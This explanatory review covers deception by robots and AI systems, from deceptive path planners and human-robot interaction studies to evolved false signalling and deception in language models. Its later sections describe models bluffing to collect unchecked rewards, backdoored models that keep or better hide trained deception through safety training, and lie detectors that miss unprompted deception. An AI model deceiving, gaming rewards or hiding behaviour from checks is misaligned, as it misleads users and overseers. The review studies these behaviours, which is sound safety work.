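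They ran the experiment 100 times on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells. Throughout the 400 rounds, the new method kept the true goal's probability lower than any other method did, though it took slightly longer routes to do so. An agent with only the first level of learning gradually lost its ability to deceive. In a separate test, a pirate chased the agent to whichever goal the observer considered most likely. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the new method.

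The explanation for this success is less certain than the result. The paper's proof that the agent anticipates the observer's learning relies on a second-order term, which measures how the agent's route affects the observer's next update, but the program Cao and colleagues tested omits such terms to save computation. The proof also assumes the simplified case in which the second level updates after every round, and in the experiments that version did no better than the simpler learner. The new method's routes became much more varied than the simpler learner's, and this variety may have helped at least as much as foresight.

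The agent also needs to know the observer's exact probabilities after every round, which a real pursuer would be unlikely to reveal. The agent might infer the pursuer's best guess from where the pursuer went, but this would give it much less information to learn from.

### Several observers with different views

A robot may also have several observers at once, some friendly and some hostile. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a weight from −1 for the most hostile to 1 for the most friendly. Where a friendly and a hostile observer can see the same place, the one whose weight is further from zero has more influence on how the robot moves there.

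In the most complicated example, two friendly observers had weights of 1 and 0.25, and two hostile ones had weights of −1 and −0.25. The planner's best route stayed out of the hostile observers' sight until it was close to the goal. Its legibility scores with the friendly observers were 0.350 and 0.349, compared with 0.328 and 0.067 for a route planned to be as clear as possible to someone with a full view.

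However, an observer with no information would score 0.333, because there were three possible goals. The new route therefore gave friendly observers very little information, and only the one with the higher weight became confident in the right goal, halfway along the route. Hiding the goal from enemies can conflict with informing friends when their views overlap, and here the planner mostly succeeded at hiding it.

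The planner needs an exact model of what each observer can see, and it assumes that their views are fixed and that they don't share information. Two hostile observers who each see too little to identify the goal might identify it by combining what they see. A friendly observer would also be a risk if the enemy could intercept its messages.

### When the defender is the deceiver

*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) reverses the usual roles. A hidden defender controls the automatic doors in a showroom and uses them to lead a diamond thief, who believes they open at random, into a trap. The same idea applies to honeypots, which are fake computer systems that lure hackers away from real ones.

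The defender plans with an MDP whose states combine the thief's position, the thief's next action and the number of steps the defender has left. At each step, it can leave the outcome to chance or choose any outcome that the thief considers possible. It expects the thief to prefer good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, so its policy includes responses to those too. Cates and colleagues classify this as purely "hiding the true", because the defender never suggests a false location for the diamond and only lets the thief keep believing that nobody controls the doors.

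They tested the method on four standard planning problems, rewarding the attacker for reaching its goal or for good results along the way. On a nine-by-nine grid, the defender reduced the attacker's expected reward from 0.83 to 0.24. In a version with four rooms, where walls limited the possible routes, the reward fell only from 0.78 to 0.48. In two problems that were more open, the defender could guarantee trapping the attacker and reduced the reward to zero, although the planner ran out of time on the two larger versions of one of them.

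The deception works only while the attacker suspects nothing, so Cates and colleagues limit how long the defender can interfere. They assume the attacker initially gives equal weight to two explanations, one in which the world works as the attacker thinks and one in which any action can lead to any state with equal probability. The defender must stop interfering before any sequence of events could be long enough to make the second explanation more likely.

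This limit probably had little effect in the grid tests. The attacker's moves went astray half the time, so even if the three wrong directions split that probability equally, each would have a one in six chance. The second explanation gives each cell of the six-by-six grid a probability of only one in 36. No sequence of moves could then make the second explanation the better one, so the defender could interfere for all 15 steps that the researchers allowed.

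The limit also doesn't account for the kind of suspicion that Cates and colleagues describe. They worry that a thief who stays in a room with three doors will notice if the same door keeps opening. If the showroom has 20 possible positions, ten such openings in a row have a probability of (1/3)¹⁰ under the thief's original beliefs and (1/20)¹⁰ under the alternative, so this thief becomes more certain that nothing is wrong. If the thief also considered the possibility that someone was holding that door open, the ten openings would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times more probable under that explanation than under the original beliefs.

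## How do people react to deceptive robots, and when may one be built?

In the planning models, a fooled observer loses time or resources. A fooled person also forms an opinion of the robot, which affects whether they will believe it or work with it again. Researchers have studied these reactions mostly through games in which a robot cheats, bluffs or teases.

### When a robot cheats

In 2010, Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, an infant-like humanoid robot. Hart describes three versions of the 20-round game in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In one, Nico played fairly. In another, it announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the third, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture before claiming the win. One of the researchers secretly controlled the robot.

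The students found a cheating robot more engaging than a fair one, which bored those who played it. Those who heard the false announcements took them for a malfunction. Those who saw the hand change called it cheating, judged the robot's character more harshly and described it with more active verbs, according to *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a 2025 systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

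Changing a gesture in full view doesn't fool anyone about who won. *HAI for Deceiving People* (Terada and Ito, 2011) therefore describes Nico's behaviour as closer to cheating than to deception. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to an openly dishonest robot than of how they react to being misled.

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, tested whether other bad behaviour would have the same effect as cheating. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. Twice, after losing a round, the robot changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player, or stretched its hand. Players spoke 35% of their words in the two rounds where it cheated, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 6.5% for stretching. Two rounds are 6.7% of the game, so stretching had essentially no effect, and an unexpected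 hand movement can't explain the reaction to cheating.

After the game, players were significantly more likely to describe the robot as an agent if it had cheated than if it had stretched. But the cheating robot didn't differ significantly from the swearing or insulting ones on this measure, so the result doesn't establish that cheating has a distinct effect. In a more informative earlier experiment by Litoiu and colleagues, which Yasuda and colleagues summarise, people saw a robot as an agent more often when it cheated to win than when it cheated to lose or tie.

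Cheating can also make a robot seem more intelligent. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues showed 179 people videos of a human or a robot playing the board game Battleship, either honestly or cheating by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating lowered trustworthiness ratings by similar amounts, from 5.38 to 1.88 on a seven-point scale for the human and from 5.63 to 2.36 for the robot. But the human's intelligence rating fell slightly, from 4.68 to 4.48, while the robot's rose from 4.95 to 5.22. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers expected less of a robot, so its cheating seemed intelligent.

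### Deception that people notice late or not at all

Terada and Ito argue that feeling deceived by a robot is evidence that a person treats it as having intentions. People can usually explain a machine's unexpected behavior as an accident or a fault, but to call it a trick, they have to suppose that the machine did it on purpose.

They tested this with a Japanese children's game in which one player chants a phrase while the others creep up, then turns to catch anyone still moving. They reported the experiment in 2010 and again in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (2011). The robot led people to believe it was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly, then suddenly sped up. The 20 participants felt more outwitted afterwards and found the robot's movement less predictable. The result fits the theory, but the researchers supplied the word "outwitted", and a person might agree with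 it without believing the robot had planned anything. Some people who lost to Dragan and colleagues' robot arm, for instance, thought a programmer had planned the trick.

In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) built a robot whose deception was meant to go unnoticed. It refereed a game of whack-a-mole and announced the winner of each round. In its deceptive mode, it gave the win to whoever had lost most often among the players who had reacted within half a second, or within a full second in another version. Players would find such a close call hard to dispute, and the designers hoped that sharing out the wins would keep people interested for longer.

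The 24 students had trouble telling the honest mode from the deceptive one, and their motivation and the game's appeal did not differ significantly between the two. Suspicion rose when an honest referee became deceptive but didn't change noticeably when a deceptive one became honest, and the more suspicious players tended to think the robot was malfunctioning. Once they learned about the deception, some players liked the idea and others lost interest because it was unfair. Players accepted lies from this robot more readily than from robots in general, perhaps because the stakes were so low.

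### A robot that teases

Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, reproduced the routine with a robot arm, a 55-centimetre rod and a toy cone attached by magnets. A sensor tracked the person's hand so that the robot could move the cone out of reach. The robot had five tricks, such as flipping the cone to the far side of the hand or swinging it away in a large arc at the last moment.

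The researchers recruited 91 people and analysed the data from 90. Each participant received the cone once directly and once with the tricks, in random order. None of them knew in advance that the study involved deception. The table shows how the tricks changed their ratings. The effect size is partial eta squared; by convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

| Rating | Change with the tricks | Effect size |
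|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Person's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

People enjoyed the teasing robot more than the direct one but trusted it less, even though the trick was harmless and they could see it was a game. The length of the routine made no significant difference to these ratings. People who had the longest version said they would pay about $9.87 for an ice cream from the teasing robot and $4.59 from the direct one. The other two groups showed no such difference, and Kim and colleagues advise caution because the answers varied so much.

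The fall in perceived safety is hard to attribute to deception alone, because the experiment had no robot that made large, fast movements without teasing. A rod swinging near someone's hand may be alarming whether or not it tricks them. Speed less easily explains the lower ratings for transparency and ethics.

### What happens to trust

Esposito and colleagues found 16 studies, with 2,663 participants, that measured how people reacted to a robot deceiving them. Trust fell in most of the studies that measured it. In one, a robot blamed its own mistake on its human partner, and the partner then gave it fewer tokens in a trust game. In another, a robot gave bad advice in a memory game, and people rated it as less reliable. The robots' misleading movements in Dragan's and Ayub's studies also reduced trust.

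The loss of trust doesn't seem to depend on whether the lie was selfish. In a driving simulation, a robot assistant falsely said there were police ahead, and 45% of the drivers in the laboratory and 31% of those online followed its advice. All the groups trusted it less when they discovered the lie, whatever apology it gave.

The main exception comes from Winkle and colleagues, whose exercise robots claimed to be excited about meeting people or to share their taste in exercise. People rated these robots as more trustworthy than one that made no such claims, and did more repetitions for them. Most either saw no deception in the claims or found it acceptable, often because the robot was obviously a machine. The two patterns are compatible if people lose trust only when they discover a deception that matters to them. Deception that people don't notice or don't mind may preserve their trust or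 even increase it.

This evidence is fairly thin. One study supplied 1,565 of the participants, and the smallest had 14. Esposito and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They also call for research on long-term effects, which a single laboratory session can't reveal.

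### Sorting deceptions by purpose and by subject

Shim and Arkin's *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* classifies deception by whether the robot deceives a human or something else, whether the robot or someone else benefits, and whether the means are physical or behavioural. These three distinctions give eight types. The squirrel robot deceived another robot for its own benefit, while a robot that praises a struggling patient deceives a human for the patient's benefit.

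The question about means is harder to apply. Esposito and colleagues count a misleading arm movement as physical and a false smile as mental, even though a robot produces both by moving its parts. The question about benefit is more useful in an ethical argument, but half of the eight types benefit someone other than the deceiver, so they aren't deception under Bond and Robinson's definition.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), instead asks what the deception is about:

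- External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot, as when a robot says that a locked door is open.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it acts pleased to see someone.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have, as when it appears to look away but goes on recording.

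Danaher argues that superficial state deception is not best thought of as deception, and that hidden state deception is a kind of betrayal. The public seems to agree, at least about hidden capacities. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey in which nearly 500 people disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed. They were more favourable towards a lie that spared a patient emotional pain.

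According to Esposito and colleagues, Sætra replies that people infer hidden states from superficial ones, so deception about either can be a betrayal. Someone who sees a robot turn its head away concludes that it has stopped watching, so if a hidden camera is still recording, the head turn and the camera are parts of the same deception.

Most planners in this field conceal where an agent is going, which would count as hidden state deception in Danaher's categories. A convoy that hides its destination from a watching assassin betrays no trust, but it would betray its own passengers if it used the same route to hide the destination from them. Applying Danaher's categories therefore also requires asking what the robot owes the observer.

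### The case for deceptive robots and the objections

In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin describes where deceptive robots might be useful. War is the most obvious case, since armies have always practised deception and the US Army had a field manual on it. Outside war, a rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm them, and a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for the patient's own good.

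Arkin wanted a debate about robot deception before the technology spread, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that such deception is justified. He wanted the debate partly because the hide-and-seek robots had received both praise and alarm. *Time* listed them among the best inventions of 2010, while a writer for *Wired* suggested the researchers had made a terrible mistake. No guidelines existed for such research, and Arkin thought roboticists or outside authorities might need to create some.

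The civilian examples rest on a utilitarian argument that a lie is right if it does more good than harm. Arkin adds that the intention is good even on a duty-based view. That is a weak reply to Kant, whom he also cites, because Kant objected to lying even from kind motives. There is also little evidence so far that such lies help. In a 2016 experiment, Shim and Arkin had a robot react happily to 34 older adults even when they kept answering wrongly. The participants reported less frustration and effort than with truthful feedback but performed no better.

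One objection is that a robot's lies also damage trust in other robots. Arkin himself warns that people may end up unable to trust their own devices. A hospital whose robots told comforting lies, for example, would give patients a reason to doubt them when they told the truth. The experiments make this objection plausible, since trust fell even after trivial tricks, but they mostly measured trust in the robot that had deceived people rather than in robots generally.

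Care robots would serve people who are frail, confused or very young, who may also be less able to recognise a pretence. Critics worry that older people could become dependent on a robot or attached to one that only simulates affection. In a study by van Maris and colleagues, 14 older adults generally reported low attachment to an emotional robot, but a few were highly attached from the start and remained so. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but an average can hide the people most at risk.

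Misuse is the objection that applies most directly to the algorithms. Arkin asks how anyone could ensure that deception developed for the military stays there. His and Wagner's test for when to deceive requires only dependence and conflicting interests, not an enemy, so a sales robot that earned more by selling customers the wrong product could pass it as easily as a robot hiding from a soldier.

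Something similar has already happened with software that pretends to have feelings. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite reports that the companion chatbot Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell upgrades. Their draft framework has four levels:

- At level 0, a machine claims no human qualities.
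- At level 1, it has some human features but reminds people that it is a machine. Babel and colleagues think this should be the standard for most uses.
- At level 2, it implies that it has aims of its own and doesn't correct people who believe it. This needs a strong reason, such as helping children learn.
- At level 3, it claims emotions or a self. They would allow this only in rare cases of life and death, such as telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die".

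This rule is stricter than Arkin's examples suggest. It might permit a robot to lie to a panicking victim in a burning building, but making a dementia patient easier to manage would not be nearly enough to justify a comforting pretence in everyday care.

The objections are weakest when the observer has agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed, or is an opponent in war whom the robot may legally mislead. They are strongest when the observer relies on the robot and would object if they found out. Rescue and care are difficult cases because the person may benefit from the deception but can't consent in advance, and a designer should at least have to show that honesty would work worse.

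*Ethics of Robotic Deception*, a later version of Arkin's essay published in *Technology and Society*, still reported no guidelines, though the engineering organisation IEEE had begun to consider the question. Researchers were still working on it in 2026, when the robotics conference RO-MAN accepted a workshop called *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI*.

### Ruses and perfidy in war

The law of war permits some deception, but Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it invites the adversary to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, and the deceiver intends to betray that belief. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

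Under the same article, ruses of war are not prohibited. A ruse misleads the adversary, or induces them to act recklessly, without breaking any rule of the law of war or inviting them to trust in that law's protection. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

Wagner and Arkin's muddy tracks are a ruse, because the soldier's decision to follow them doesn't depend on any belief about legal protection. They would still be a ruse if they led into an ambush. If the robot showed a white flag to draw the soldier out of cover and then shot him, that would be perfidy.

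The law protects wounded people and not damaged machines, so having a robot pretend to have broken down would probably be a lawful ruse, unless the robot also suggested that an injured person was inside. Painting a red cross on the robot would be unlawful even if nobody came to harm, because a separate article of the treaty forbids misuse of the emblem.

None of the planners described so far represents these distinctions. A path planner treats a hospital like any other possible decoy goal. Driving towards a hospital doesn't claim protection, but a planner that could also choose a vehicle's markings or signals might select posing as an ambulance as the best way to mislead the observer. Its designers would have to exclude that option. Like deception under Mahon's definition, perfidy also requires intent, which suggests attributing it to the people who design and use the robot.

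The United States has signed but not ratified the 1977 treaty. It is bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously" but allow ruses.

### Whether anyone has deployed one

There is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a deceptive planner of the kinds described here, in war or civilian life. The published tests took place in simulations, laboratories and online studies. Root and colleagues' helicopter flights, which had no lookouts to deceive, came closest to field conditions.

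Armed forces use dummy vehicles and other decoys, which can mislead an enemy without a program that predicts what the enemy will believe. They would have good reason to keep a working deceptive planner secret, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that military robots use one than to doubt that civilian robots do.

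## How does deception by design differ from deception that emerges from reward?

Nearly all the robots and planners described so far mislead an observer because someone designed them to. Robots can also start to mislead one another without being designed to. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots that earned points only for finding food and avoiding poison. Some evolved to send false signals about where the food was.

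### Robots that evolved false signals

Ten robots at a time searched a square arena, three metres on a side, with one food source and one poison source. Both gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere, but a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Turning on the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once.

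Each robot's controller was a tiny neural network. Its ten inputs encoded food, poison, and the amount of red and blue light in each of four directions. Its three outputs controlled the two tracks and the blue light. A genome of 240 bits set the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs. The researchers started with random genomes and ran 100 colonies per generation for 500 generations. They chose the parents of each new generation from the best fifth, then recombined and mutated their genomes.

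Some colonies consisted of ten identical robots and others of ten unrelated ones. The researchers chose parents either by individual score or by taking every robot from the colonies with the best average scores. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with blue lights and 20 times without.

| Robots in a colony | Basis for choosing parents | Where robots tended to use the light | Effect of having lights on the colony's score |
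|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colony score | Near the food (12 runs) or near the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Identical | Individual score | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Far from the food | Lower |

In the first three combinations, the robots' responses generally matched the signals. Where robots lit up near the food, others approached blue light, and where they lit up near the poison, others mostly avoided the light. Floreano and colleagues measured this by placing a robot 50 centimetres from one that had its light on and checking whether the first robot moved closer.

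In the last combination, the light appeared far from the food in all 20 runs, yet robots still tended to approach it in 17 of them. Only a robot's own score counted here, and luring a rival away improved its chance of a place at the food. Among identical robots, this deception brings little benefit because the rival carries the same genome. When whole colonies compete, a robot that lowers its colony's score also lowers its own chance of becoming a parent.

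The comparison is good causal evidence because only the breeding rules differed, while the arena, the controller and the points stayed the same. The researchers were surprised that robots kept following a misleading light, and the reason is less clear. They suggested that robots in early generations used their lights at random. Since successful robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light was there, and approaching it helped other robots find food. Later robots could then exploit that habit to mislead others.

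### From false signals to hidden food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation with unrelated robots and individual selection. They first forced every robot to turn its light on at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, blue light concentrated around it, and from about the tenth generation robots were significantly attracted to the light. So a robot could reveal the food's location just by staying there with its light flashing.

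The researchers then let the robots' use of their lights evolve. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the light indicated the food's direction. The measure peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and fell sharply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots used their lights less near the food than near the poison.

The robots never completely stopped revealing where the food was, and they remained weakly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues argue that as robots conceal food, their lights become a less reliable guide to it, so other robots respond to the lights less and a robot loses less by leaving its own on. The data support this only moderately. The pressure to stop lighting up near food rose and fell with other robots' attraction to the light, but the average correlation was 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

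Weak selection pressure also left the robots' behavior varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. The robots' lasting attraction to light suggests that following it still helped a little on average. The robots in this later result therefore deceived mostly by hiding true information, whereas those in the 2007 experiment gave false information by lighting up far from the food.

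### Four questions about each deceiver

The evolved and designed robots differ in who specified the deception. The table also compares where each system represents the falsehood, whether anyone can predict when it will deceive, and what would stop the deception.

| | Where the falsehood is | Who chose the target and occasion | Whether one can predict it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
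| Hide-and-seek robot | In a matrix of what the seeker should believe | The designers, though the robot chose the false trail | Yes, from the payoffs and two thresholds | Skipping the step that selects a false signal |
| Squirrel robot | Only in the designers' plan | The designers | Yes, it deceives whenever it detects a competitor | Deleting the switch to the false patrol |
| Linear-programming planner | In the beliefs it predicts for the observer | The designers, though the solver chose where to feint | Yes, by solving the program | Replacing the deception cost with distance |
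| Evolved robots | In no identifiable part of the network | Nobody | For a breeding rule, partly; for one robot, only by testing it | Disabling the lights or changing the breeding rule and evolving again |

Designed deception and deception that emerges from reward are hard to tell apart by checking whether the system represents a false belief. The squirrel robot's designers meant it to create a false belief, but the robot itself has no more concept of one than the evolved robots do.

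A better way to separate the cases is to ask who decided whom to deceive and when. The hide-and-seek robot and the planner make some choices themselves, but only among options that a designer labelled as deceptive. Floreano and colleagues supplied a light, a shortage of space and a scoring rule, none of which specified whom to mislead or when.

Deception is also easy to switch off in the designed systems, because their designers kept it separate from everything else. Disabling the evolved robots' blue lights would stop their false signals, but in the other three combinations it would also stop honest signals that helped the colony. Cutting only the connection from the food sensor to the light might not be enough, because the camera also responds to the food's red glow, and further evolution could restore the behaviour through another connection.

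### When the reward itself asks for deception

Fatemi and colleagues' agent combines features of both kinds. It earned a bonus for visiting places where an observer would be misled. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* puts such agents in a separate category, "deceptive reinforcement learning", because their training objective explicitly includes deception. The survey also cites Lewis and Miller's agent in this category, although nobody rewarded its learners for deceiving.

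Fatemi and colleagues designed their agent to deceive. After training, though, its deception is as hard to locate as an evolved robot's. Deleting the bonus from the training program would not change the finished network.

Hubinger and others deliberately trained language models to deceive when a particular trigger appeared. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and that one of them taught the models to conceal it better. The deception was as deliberate as the squirrel robot's, but the researchers could not simply delete it. How easily a deception can be removed therefore depends more on whether it is in a readable program or in learned connections than on whether somebody intended it.

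### When a game makes bluffing pay

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a simple game whose payoffs include no term for deception. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which it is. The army defends or retreats, and its enemy sees this before deciding whether to attack. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

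In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 points by bluffing, compared with 1 if it retreated. The enemy knows that a defending army might be weak, but leaving it alone is the right choice nine times in ten.

This bluff is emergent, like the bluffing of poker programs that learned only to win money, but anyone who knows the payoffs can predict it exactly. If the army were strong only 40% of the time and always defended, the enemy would attack. A weak army would therefore bluff only two times in three, so that a defending army would be strong exactly half the time and the enemy would gain nothing by attacking. Emergent deception is hard to predict only when nobody can solve the game, as with the evolving robots.

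Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the bluff. One removed the link between the army's action and the enemy's decision during training. The army then learned to retreat when weak, because bluffing no longer affected the enemy. But in their other game, the deceiver could earn points only by influencing the observer, so without that link it learned nothing. As with the blue lights, the difficulty is that cutting off influence also stops honest communication.

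The other method, called shielding, checks every new policy for deception and rejects any that fails. It produced the best honest play in both games. However, it needs an honest policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

### Whether the deceiver intends to deceive

The check in the shielding method comes from a definition that Ward and others had proposed earlier. It resembles Mahon's definition of deception but replaces his mental terms with tests of behaviour. One agent deceives another if it meets three conditions:

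- It intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent has a false belief.
- It does not hold that belief itself.

An agent believes a statement, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test for intention by asking whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money without a fire, he wouldn't start one, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

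A weak army passes this test, because it would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack. The linear-programming planner also passes, at least if the test concerns the observer's belief. If the observer were certain that the agent was heading for the decoy, whatever it did, every state would have a deception cost of zero, and the planner would choose the route with the fewest moves. The hide-and-seek robot would also have no reason to lay a false trail if the seeker were certain to go the wrong way anyway.

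The squirrel robot would keep deceiving even if deception no longer helped it. If a fence kept the competitor away from every store, the robot would still visit empty places when it saw an orange ball. A single evolved robot would also keep using its light in the same way, because its network is fixed for life. The evolving population does adjust, though. If robots stopped responding to blue light, selection would no longer favor using it deceptively in later generations.

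This definition therefore groups two designed systems with the bluffing army, and the squirrel robot with the individual evolved robot. It sorts deceptions by whether the deceiver adjusts to its effect on the observer, rather than by origin. This is useful because a deceiver that adjusts may find a new trick when the old one fails, while the squirrel robot would just repeat its patrol. However, the behavioural test depends on its assumptions. Ward and colleagues show that it agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and aims if the agent adapts optimally to changes, which trained systems often don't do.

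*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a related test for language models, in which a model is trained on invented documents that change its beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the model then adopts a style of code because it has learned that the grader rewards it, it could be trying to please either the grader or the user. The test therefore makes what the grader rewards conflict with what the user wants, so that the model's behaviour shows which it follows.

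### How little deception requires

None of these systems needed much capability to deceive. The designed ones ran on fixed rules, simple probability calculations or a standard solver. The evolved robots needed the least, since their settings fit in 240 bits (30 bytes).

So a system can be too simple to understand deception and still mislead others when selection or reward favours it. But each of these systems deceived in only one kind of situation, and evolution or the designers had already solved much of the problem. Evolution took hundreds of generations to fit one signal to one arena, and the squirrel robot's designers knew the competitor's rule in advance. These robots are not evidence that it is easy to deceive across many situations, which requires a system to recognise what is true in each, predict what a new observer will believe, and find a suitable signal.

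Starace and colleagues cite Hagendorff's finding that advanced language models could understand and induce false beliefs while earlier ones could not. They infer that every sufficiently capable model will develop this ability. Even if they are right, a model that can deceive will not necessarily tend to do so. In Floreano and colleagues' experiment, robots with the same sensors and network size became honest or deceptive depending on how the researchers chose their parents.

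### A language model that learns to bluff

Language models have misled people in tests without being told to. Starace and colleagues call this deception without design and say that no reward signal encouraged it. Tests of finished models can't establish that no reward encouraged the deception, because they don't show what the models were rewarded for in training. To find out whether reward causes deception, researchers have to change the reward and see whether the deception changes.

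Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied deception that emerges from reward in small models. In one task, a model judged whether a computer program was correct. It could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it could answer "correct", which testing can't fully confirm. The researchers gave a fixed reward, b, for "correct" without checking it, and a larger reward, r, for "buggy" with a valid example. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always receive b.

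The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that receive above-average rewards. If the model finds a valid example with probability p and receives a reward of r for it, an honest attempt receives pr on average, while a bluff receives b. Training should therefore preserve honesty if pr is greater than b. With a success rate of 0.77, for instance, r would have to be more than about 1.3 times b.

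Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure, in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. On the easier puzzles, both models trained at a ratio of 0.80 fell to giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. At 0.95, four models first became much less honest and then recovered, ending with honest answers 68% to 85% of the time.

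They recovered because practice made their honest attempts more successful, which raised p. To confirm this, the researchers ran a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The lottery gave the same average reward at the start but gave the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a checker, five stayed or became honest again and two ended in between.

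This is strong causal evidence, because the researchers changed the reward while holding the starting model and task fixed. They also recorded a prediction before one set of runs, and the results matched it. The recoveries weaken Starace and colleagues' suggestion that emergent deception should be even harder to remove than the kind Hubinger and others deliberately trained into models, because some of the emergent deception disappeared under the same reward that had produced it.

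The evidence covers only models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and many of the estimated thresholds depend on a single run at each end. The researchers also deliberately designed a reward that favored bluffing. They showed what such a reward does, but not how often commercial models are trained with one.

### Training to win customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a more natural reward. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, then trained each on the messages the audience preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

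The percentage increases make the changes sound larger than they are. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%. If it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, which could easily be chance. The same model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. But the other model's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

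The study is weaker evidence about cause than Bottman and Oblomkov's because it only compares models before and after training. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have separated the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of extra training of any kind.

A reward that conflicts with honesty doesn't always produce more lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents that could save their company money by denying customers something they are owed. It first checks that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that it doesn't count an honest mistake as a lie. Rewards that favoured the company did not significantly raise the rate of lying, while training for honesty significantly lowered it. The effect of a conflicting reward may depend on whether lying earns more during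 training, as it did for the bluffing models and the unrelated robots.

### Whether lie detectors would notice

Researchers often test lie detectors on deception they have produced themselves. *Did you lie?* (2026), for example, uses models prompted to lie and models trained to hide a behaviour. Both kinds of model deceive by design, so a detector's success on them doesn't show that it would catch deception that emerged from reward.

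Detectors that recognise prompted deception may not recognise deception that arises without a prompt. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internal activity of two language models. The detectors recognised prompted deception almost perfectly, but did little or no better than chance when the models deceived unprompted.

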